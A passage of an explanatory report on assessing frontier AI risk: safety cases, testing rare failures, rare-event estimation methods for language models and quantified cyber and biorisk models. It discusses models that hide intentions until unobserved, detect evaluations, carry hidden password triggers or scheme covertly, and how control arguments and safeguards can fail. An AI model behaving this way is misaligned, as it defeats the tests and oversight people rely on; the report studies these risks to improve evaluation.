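Nobody has had to estimate how many groups will attempt an attack. In the earlier numerical example, somebody would have had to guess how much the reviewer's discovery raised a group's chance of making a workable plan. But the top claim is about "serious" danger, and the company chose the danger mark of 50%. A reviewer who thinks the mark should be 30% has no agreed limit to appeal to.

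### Arguments for more capable models

The example is what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, which is that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. They describe three other types. A control argument is that monitoring, isolation or other restrictions would stop the model from causing a catastrophe even if it could otherwise do so. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. A deference argument relies on AI advisers whose judgement about safety is at least as good as that of human experts. Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond could be safe because the robber is an infant, is in jail or doesn't steal, or because the head of a security firm says it is safe.

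Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in order as models improve. An inability argument is practical and can be very strong, but it works only for weak models, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. A trustworthiness argument has to rule out a model that behaves well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave, and they think ruling this out will probably take fundamental advances in research. A deference argument first needs a trustworthiness argument about the advisers. They rate 16 specific arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three. The arguments become harder to make as the models become more dangerous, which is a serious problem for the whole approach.

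Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules and think safety cases suit an industry in which experts don't yet know which precautions work, developers know much more than the regulator, and there are few enough companies for the regulator to review each case properly. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. But a safety case can be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator has reviewed it well. A weak case might also pass because the reviewer's judgement was poor.

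Safety cases would also make companies justify their own policies. Many developers have a safety framework that sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards they will add at each one. Buhl and colleagues say that a company must show that its model is below a threshold and also explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release.

Habli and colleagues think that most AI safety cases are too narrow because they consider a model's capabilities apart from the people and organisations that use it. They propose a BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and people's control over their own lives. An integrated case connects technical claims to claims about the wider system, and a grounded one follows established safety practice. The BIG argument links an ethical argument, an argument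 about the whole system, and arguments about the general-purpose or specialised models inside it.

Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. It might recommend a drug to raise blood pressure when the patient's is already high. Clinicians can recognise that danger, and engineers can penalise the recommendation during training. The safety case should let a reviewer trace the connection between the danger and the penalty. Habli and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose model can't carry out a biological attack by itself, because somebody has to want to do it and have the materials.

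This works best when the developer knows how people will use the system. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard it is to assess an electric car motor without knowing which car it will go into, since a car might have one motor per wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. A chatbot that millions of people can use for anything could end up in far more settings than a motor. A developer could still use the BIG structure, but its argument about the whole system would have to cover broad types of use, which would weaken it.

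### Testing the developer's understanding

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that evaluators test the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understands what sort of model it has and why training produced it. The requirement would become stricter as the model's capabilities increased.

Hubinger is concerned about deception. Tests of behaviour work reasonably well for capabilities, because developers can train a model on a dangerous task and see how well it does. If the model hid its ability, it would get worse results, and the training would push it to improve. But a model with bad intentions that pretends to be well behaved gets good results, so training doesn't push it to change, and its developers have no reliable measure of its real intentions to train it against. Hubinger's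 follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), repeats that tests of alignment will probably have to look at how a model works as well as what it does.

Hubinger also argues that catching a deceptive model may be harder than avoiding one. If a regulator accepted good behaviour in tests as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to work on avoiding deception. Requiring them to understand their models would direct their effort towards that problem. The public would probably find this requirement reasonable, since few other industries release powerful products they don't understand.

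Developers would have difficulty proving that they understand their models. Hubinger wants a standard that doesn't prescribe one research method and that requires enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, including rare ones. No method that existed in 2023 met this standard. Causal scrubbing, for example, checks a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour by altering the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, but a developer could pass without explaining anything by declaring every part relevant. Another option is to have developers predict how a model will behave in new situations, but they could do that by training a similar model and observing it, without understanding either one.

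In comments on the proposal, Hubinger suggested a more modest test, requiring developers to explain every failure after it happened. A regulator could introduce this test much sooner, and a company that repeatedly couldn't explain its failures would be in an awkward position. Hubinger acknowledged that the test wouldn't help with a first failure that nobody could recover from.

### What understanding adds

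Understanding a system can reveal hazards that nobody has quantified, which is one reason to require it. Leveson's account of the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery includes a drum that was too small, a control board that misled its operators, trailers too close to a dangerous unit, and managers who ignored warnings. Few of these causes were random equipment failures, so better estimates of how often valves and pumps fail would not have revealed most of them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a wider class of accidents in which every part meets its specification but the parts interact in ways that nobody anticipated.

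Competent risk analysts also search for hazards before they calculate anything, and a safety case can omit a hazard just as a calculation can. Clymer and colleagues say the specialists who look for ways to misuse a model will inevitably miss some. The advantage of a safety case is that the regulator examines the search itself, so a careless search is a reason to refuse approval even if no one can yet say how much risk it missed.

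An explanation also shows a company what to fix. A company that knows only that its risk is four times the limit doesn't know where to start. In the biological example, the reviewer's experiment identified the ability to use scientific papers as the problem. But a detailed risk model can also show which step contributes most to the risk, and supporters of numerical targets could reasonably reply that they want such a model too.

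Understanding matters most where data is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some critical systems must fail less than once in a billion uses, and that engineers can't establish this by testing alone but also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for AI for now, which makes this argument much weaker for frontier models than for conventional software.

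One proposal is to surround the AI with simpler systems that engineers understand, which check what it does and step in when necessary. The developer would then have to demonstrate that it understands these guards, and could assume very little about the AI. However, the guards need a clear definition of what is unsafe. Engineers can define a safe speed for a vehicle fairly easily, but defining which conversations about biology are dangerous is much harder.

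Finally, a safety case leaves responsibility with the people who know the system, as the Robens committee wanted. A company that follows a regulator's list of precautions can blame the regulator if the list was wrong, but one that makes its own argument can't do so as easily. Buhl and colleagues add that making its own argument gives a company more reason to invent better precautions.

The people who know the system best also have the most to gain from its approval. Leveson warns that by the time a design is finished, the pressure not to find a major problem can be so strong that the safety review becomes a formality. She cites the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 as a typical result. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", and that regulators fund these experts so that both sides put in similar effort. This seems sensible,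 since a regulator who reads only the company's argument may not notice what it leaves out. However, Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work, and say that industries adopt them because they seem reasonable.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that researchers mostly treat a safety case as a way to justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers who don't use these methods can't cite the record of aviation or nuclear power as a reason to trust AI safety cases.

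Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. For each hazard, the developer would try to eliminate it, then reduce what remained, and then have a named person decide whether to accept the rest or spend more on reducing it. The developer would also keep a log of the hazards and what it did about them. The biological misuse case above would fail this standard because it covers only tests and security for a finished model. The company would also have to account for the dangerous biology in its training data, explain how it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and describe the further safeguards for requests the model failed to refuse.

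Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety cases into fixed standards where possible, but Feakins and colleagues think this defeats their purpose, which is to fit the argument to the system. Feakins and colleagues also say Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They found a published template for cyberattacks that places evidence directly under a claim, without an argument to explain why the evidence supports it.

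The criticism of late safety cases is convincing, because a company that has spent heavily on training a model will be reluctant to discover that it should have used different data. But careful development can't replace tests of the finished model, because developers can follow a good process and still get a model with abilities they didn't expect. The proposal also leaves the company with the difficult decision of whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%, and say that the developer may then accept the remainder. If the risk is catastrophic, the developer would be accepting a danger that falls mostly on other people.

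### How much confidence is enough?

A safety case usually ends in a yes or a no, but the people deciding whether to release a model also need to know how far to trust the argument. Barrett and colleagues try to express that trust as a probability, much as we can be 95% confident in a forecast of sun if the forecaster's predictions of sun are right 19 times in 20.

They apply the idea to part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that the company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The company would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within another. The claim holds only if these three steps and four supporting assumptions all hold. If the seven components are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of their probabilities, so 95% confidence overall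 requires about 99.3% for each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead and gives almost the same answer. With illustrative values between 60% and 90% for the components, multiplying gives only 17%, and the cautious method gives zero.

The same arithmetic applies to the case about biological misuse. If the company were 90% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and they were independent, it could be only 59% sure of the top claim. To be 95% sure of the top claim, it would have to be about 99% sure of each sub-claim, including the claim that its specialists had found all the main ways to misuse the model. It's hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence.

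With these figures, adding a sub-claim always lowers the total, so a thorough case that states all its assumptions can score worse than a careless one that leaves some out. The components also may not be independent, for example if the same overworked team must both detect attacks and shut down the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible figures are very difficult to obtain, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. They report that Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, would use it mainly for less critical systems.

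Even without these calculations, a safety case needs some definition of "safe enough", and that definition is often a number. Clymer and colleagues suggest a chance of catastrophe below 0.1% over the period of use. Buhl and colleagues' sample case limits the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million a year. Buhl's co-authors include Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who also wrote the proposal for risk thresholds, so the two approaches are less separate than they appear.

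Doubt about the argument also adds to the risk. Suppose the company is 95% confident in its case about biological misuse, and that if the case is wrong, the model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major attack. The 5% doubt adds 5 in 100,000 a year to the risk. That is five times the company's limit in the earlier numerical example, and 500 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sample case. To meet even the looser limit, the company would have to be at least 99% confident in the whole argument.

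## What testing can show about rare failures

The obvious way to measure how often a model fails is to run it many times and count the failures, which works when failures are common. If a model gets 50 out of 1,000 questions wrong, its error rate on similar questions is probably near 5%. But numerical targets for catastrophe concern failures so rare that a company will probably see none in its tests, and seeing none proves much less than most people expect.

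### The limit after a clean test

If a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next, the chance of it getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which this chance is 5%, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

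After 1,000 tests without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. That figure is the 95% upper limit. The true rate might be a thousand times lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

The limit falls slowly as testing continues. Airliner systems must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines running side by side. A single failure in that time would mean starting again or testing for longer.

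AI companies can test faster than that because they can run thousands of conversations at once. But the public also uses their models on an enormous scale. The last column of this table assumes a billion conversations a day.

| Clean test conversations | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
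| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ten million conversations without a failure would be a very large test, but the result would still be consistent with 300 failures a day. That rate may not matter for rude remarks, but it matters a great deal for usable weapon plans.

Published tests are often much smaller. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be about 1 in 930. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the company's report on its tests of the model), which gives one result as 0.0% of samples, and they say that a result of zero is not a rate.

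The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the model stays the same, and that the grader detects every failure. Graders are often AI models, and they make mistakes. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

### Very high reliability in software

Safety engineers worked through this problem in the early 1990s, as computers took over more of the control of aircraft and industrial plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA (1993), starts from the premise that a program's faults are there from the beginning, and it fails when an input triggers one. Their example is a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

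Programmers usually fix each bug they find while testing, though, so the program improves. Butler and Finelli tried to measure this improvement and project it forwards, using data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight standard, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

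*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them helps less. In one military-style command system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

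Littlewood and Strigini also estimated that if a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, someone with no other information should put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. An engineer who already had good reasons to trust the program could be more optimistic, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons, and the engineer would have to defend them.

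A good record with the same development method is one possible reason, but a weak one. If a method has produced eight successes in eight projects, the same kind of calculation gives a 90% chance that the ninth will succeed, which is far too low for a system that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with other evidence would justify only slightly stronger claims.

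Another option is redundancy, where three teams each write a version of the program and the computer follows the majority. If each version failed once in a million runs, two of the three would fail on the same run only about 3 times in a trillion. But as with a company's two filters, multiplying the rates works only if the failures are independent.

Separately written versions of a program usually don't fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies even to teams that never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

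Testing can't establish that the versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a failure rate about 300 times lower than the real one.

None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini note that American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but that nobody could have known from tests beforehand that they would. Butler and Finelli thought engineers would have to either accept lower reliability requirements or give up proving reliability by experiment, and they liked neither option.

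### Extra difficulties with AI

Both papers assume that engineers can make their tests resemble real use. This is harder for a general-purpose model, since people can ask it anything in any words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often several small models would give harmful answers to particular requests, then had another AI reword the requests without trying to trick the models. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 28%. A company that tested the original question a million times would probably have concluded that the model was safe.

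Some users also search for failures. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots and self-driving cars, distinguishes natural conditions, such as weather, from adversarial ones. Fog is no more common for a car that drives badly in it, but people trying to defeat a safety measure adapt to its weaknesses. He and colleagues suggest judging the system against the worst that such people could reasonably do.

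*SCARCE* (2026) addresses the same problem in terms of how often a model breaks its safety rules when a stated fraction of its users are attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 1 attack in 1,000 succeeds. Ten million test conversations with the same mix of users would contain about one successful attack, while ten million without attackers would contain none. Neither test would give any warning of the jump in risk if someone later published a reliable way around the safeguards.

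Companies often retrain their models, rewrite the instructions that guide them and connect them to new tools. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bug fixes applies to each of these changes, because failure-free tests of the old version count as evidence about the new one only if the change couldn't have made things worse. In ordinary software, an engineer can often work out which functions a change affects, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour in areas that nobody meant to touch. A cautious regulator would therefore want most of the tests repeated.

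Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If someone finds a way to make one copy misbehave, the same trick will probably work on the others. The 3/*n* limit applies to the average failure rate and doesn't show whether failures cluster. An average of 300 failures a day could mean 300 every day, or about 110,000 on one day of the year and none on the others. The second pattern could be much more dangerous, for example if the copies were running parts of a power grid. Using one copy to check another's work won't help much, since both may well make the same mistake.

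Finally, a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. System cards published in 2026 report signs that some new models can detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even a billion tests without a failure would reveal almost nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. This is a worse problem than a small sample because more tests of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

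### Estimating rare failures from common ones

Researchers can measure rare failures without waiting for them to happen in normal use, by making a failure more common in tests, measuring it, and calculating back to its normal rate. The classic method is importance sampling. Suppose 1 real conversation in a million has some feature that can lead to failure. A researcher builds a test set in which half the conversations have the feature, which makes it 500,000 times as common as in real use. If 100 of 1,000 tests fail, and all 100 failures have the feature, the raw rate is 1 in 10. Dividing by 500,000 gives a real rate of 1 in 5 million, from only 1,000 tests.

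In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often very small models, with one, two or four layers, would choose a particular word or word fragment as their next output, given random inputs of a certain type. They first ran about 4 billion inputs of each type to find the true probabilities, and picked outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best. Fitting a statistical pattern to the model's internal activity did worse, but still better than random testing.

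Wu and Hilton are interested in that alternative because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be impossible even when the failure rate is easy to work out. Their example is a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of how likely that output is. A search could similarly fail to find a hidden trigger in a model, such as a secret password that makes it misbehave.

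Later tests exposed weaknesses in both methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran them on the same models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the other method tended to overestimate them. Wu and Hilton had corrected such errors with an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from one output to another. A regulator would probably prefer overestimates, because a false zero could lead it to approve a dangerous model.

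In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a different method on much larger models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude. They observed that a request that a model refuses nearly every time still has a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They measured this chance for each request in a small test set and used the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. They found that −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*, where *p* is the highest chance among *n* requests.

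Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests gets a harmful answer 1 time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 1 in 470 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. A company that saw no harmful answers in its small test could conclude that some would soon appear after release.

The predictions were fairly good. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. But they never predicted more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean predicting six orders of magnitude beyond it. They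 also assumed that real requests would come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers wouldn't adapt.

Several methods from 2026 make the model more likely to fail. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sampled harmful answers from that version, and reweighted them to match the original model's probabilities. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reichherzer and colleagues reversed the effect of safety training until failures became common, then worked back to the original failure rate. In one example, a model trained to write secure code occasionally wrote a password check that could leak information. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing, for failures as rare as about 1 in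 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and does more of the sampling from partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of the rarest events so far, down to 1 in a billion. They retrained copies of two small models to make chosen events more likely. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in their main test, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. An error that large would be acceptable for deciding which of two dangers to work on first, but not for deciding whether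 a model is just inside a legal limit.

Most of these events were particular words appearing in the output, which is much simpler than a model helping to plan an attack. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could use a shortcut to calculate the true probabilities. Without such a shortcut, checking a 1 in a billion estimate to within about 10% would take around 100 billion runs. So researchers can check their methods on fairly rare realistic failures or extremely rare artificial events, but not yet on extremely rare realistic failures.

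These methods have improved quickly, and companies should use them because they are plainly better than just reporting that tests found zero failures. How far a regulator can rely on them depends mostly on whether the worst failures are rarer versions of the ones researchers can already produce. Extrapolation is well suited to a model that refuses a dangerous request 99,999 times in 100,000 and then answers it, but it is much harder for a model that waits to misbehave until it is sure nobody is testing it. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a range of inputs wide enough to include anything it might meet after release, and estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour across all of them. That would be very valuable if it worked, but nobody has shown that it works on a large model.

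### Rates that tests can measure well

Many useful failure rates are high enough to measure by testing. If a company sends a fixed set of 10,000 dangerous requests to a filter and the filter misses 120, the miss rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 1.4%. If the filter misses none, the company can be 95% confident that the filter would miss fewer than 3 in 10,000 requests of the same kind. A regulator could keep the requests secret so that the company can't train the filter on them, and repeat the test whenever the filter changes.

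The same approach works for ordinary mistakes, where differences between models can be large enough to detect without billions of tests. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of freely downloadable models by severity on a fixed set of questions. In one of the more severe categories, two of the smallest models made between 53,000 and 63,000 errors per million questions, and two of the best made about 3,000.

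Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts and multiplied each failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict incidents after release. It made these predictions under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the next added any answer where the model should have refused, and the broadest added gibberish. The regulator should set the definition before testing, because a company that chooses it after seeing the results can pick one that makes its model look safer.

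A measured miss rate also applies only to the requests in the test. Attackers will write new ones, and a filter that catches 99% of last year's tricks may catch far fewer of next year's. The company can pay people to attack the filter and add the attacks they find to the test. This keeps the miss rate reasonably current, but the rate still doesn't predict how often the filter will miss future attacks.

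Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that no piece of software in it has to be almost perfect. They cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from other protection. About 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and many AI safeguards could be tested that many times. A company could measure each safeguard separately, but the results would again be hard to combine because safeguards can fail together. To estimate risk, the company would also need figures for the attackers, which no test of the model can supply.

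## Probabilities from experts and risk models

Expert judgement is usually the best available source for estimating the number of attackers and the damage they would do. An analyst can ask experts to estimate the total risk, or can build a risk model, which divides the path from hazard to harm into many small steps and combines the experts' estimates for each step.

### Building a quantified risk model

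SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed a detailed method for quantifying AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

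The analysts first estimate each factor for attacks made without AI, using crime reports, security companies' data and past cases. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps, such as breaking into a network and moving between its computers, and include a step only if failing at it would end the attack.

Suppose 100 groups each attack 20 small companies a year. An attack has five steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $400,000. The chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the groups succeed about 62 times a year and cause $25 million of damage. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60% and attracts another 50 groups, the damage rises to about $93 million. Together, these modest changes nearly quadruple the damage, and modest errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

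The analysts use benchmark scores to connect the estimates to a particular AI model. SaferAI chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty, then ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain level. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts discuss their reasons and then estimate again. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to get and combine estimates from specialists.

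The analysts combine the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results show how likely each level of damage is. The analysts store the model as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. When they enter a new benchmark score, every estimate that depends on it changes.

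### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and the nine who accepted had to make 50 estimates each. This scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the parts of five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

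In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The estimate for phishing rose the most. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks.

The ransomware scenario shows how uncertain these figures are. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities. A few very high values pulled the average of their combined distribution above the middle half of the results. A company could therefore exceed a limit on average damage but meet the same limit on median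 damage.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. One reason was that the simulated experts predicted that current AI would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. Another was a flaw in how they expressed uncertainty, since they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the damage per attack without AI is most likely $2 million but could range from $1 million to $40 million, the average is about $8.2 million. If a simulated expert then estimates that the damage with AI is most likely $3 million, with a range of $2 million to $6 million, the average falls to about $3.3 million, even though the most likely damage has risen.

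Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders didn't respond, both of which would tend to make the estimates too high.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, modelled a different threat in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). It considered programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The main obstacle for attackers is finding a way into widely used software that gives them control without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI asked a small group of experts and forecasters how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled if AI made the ability to find such a way in widely available, and expected yearly damage rose two- to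 fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The figures are rough, but they give companies a good reason to test their models for this ability.

### Many small questions or one large one

Breaking a risk into steps makes each question easier, but analysts can introduce errors when they combine the answers. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent. If experts think AI is equally likely to give attackers a 20% or an 80% chance of success at each of five steps, the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying gives about 3%. But an AI that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the chance is either 20% at every step or 80% at every step, the overall chance is the average of 0.2⁵ and 0.8⁵, or about 16%, which is about five times as high. SaferAI's simulation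 captures some of this effect by drawing all its values from one expert at a time, since an expert who is worried about one step may be worried about them all. It doesn't capture an individual expert's uncertainty about whether AI will be good at hacking in general.

Modelling these connections requires many more estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that ten factors form 45 pairs, any of which might be related. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network that includes such connections and the defences that SaferAI leaves out. But an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate probabilities, and few experts could sensibly estimate that many.

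In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic suggested asking experts to estimate the total damage instead. Criminals launch many more attacks once an attack becomes profitable, and companies spend more on defence once their losses grow. An expert can account for both effects, but a model that multiplies fixed factors can't. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more often, and that a single total wouldn't show which step contributes most to the risk. The critic answered that if experts agree about the steps but not the total, they must disagree with the organisers' model of how the steps connect.

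For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute directly asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how that chance would change if AI models passed certain tests. The experts thought it would rise substantially.

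The critic is probably right about accuracy, because leaving out how criminals and defenders respond could matter more than a poor estimate of any one step. But a regulator can't check the reasoning behind an overall estimate given without its steps. It could ask the same experts for both an overall estimate and estimates of each step, and treat a large gap between the two results as a sign that the model is missing something.

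### Bands instead of single figures

A single figure can look much more precise than the judgement behind it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) instead has assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment, a general name for event-tree and fault-tree calculations. They can often rely on the failure records of pumps and switches, but nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates.

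The assessors examine the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace each possible harm forwards from its source and backwards from its result, and record their evidence and assumptions. This search is broader than SaferAI's, which covers nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. To estimate a likelihood, the assessors multiply the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm.

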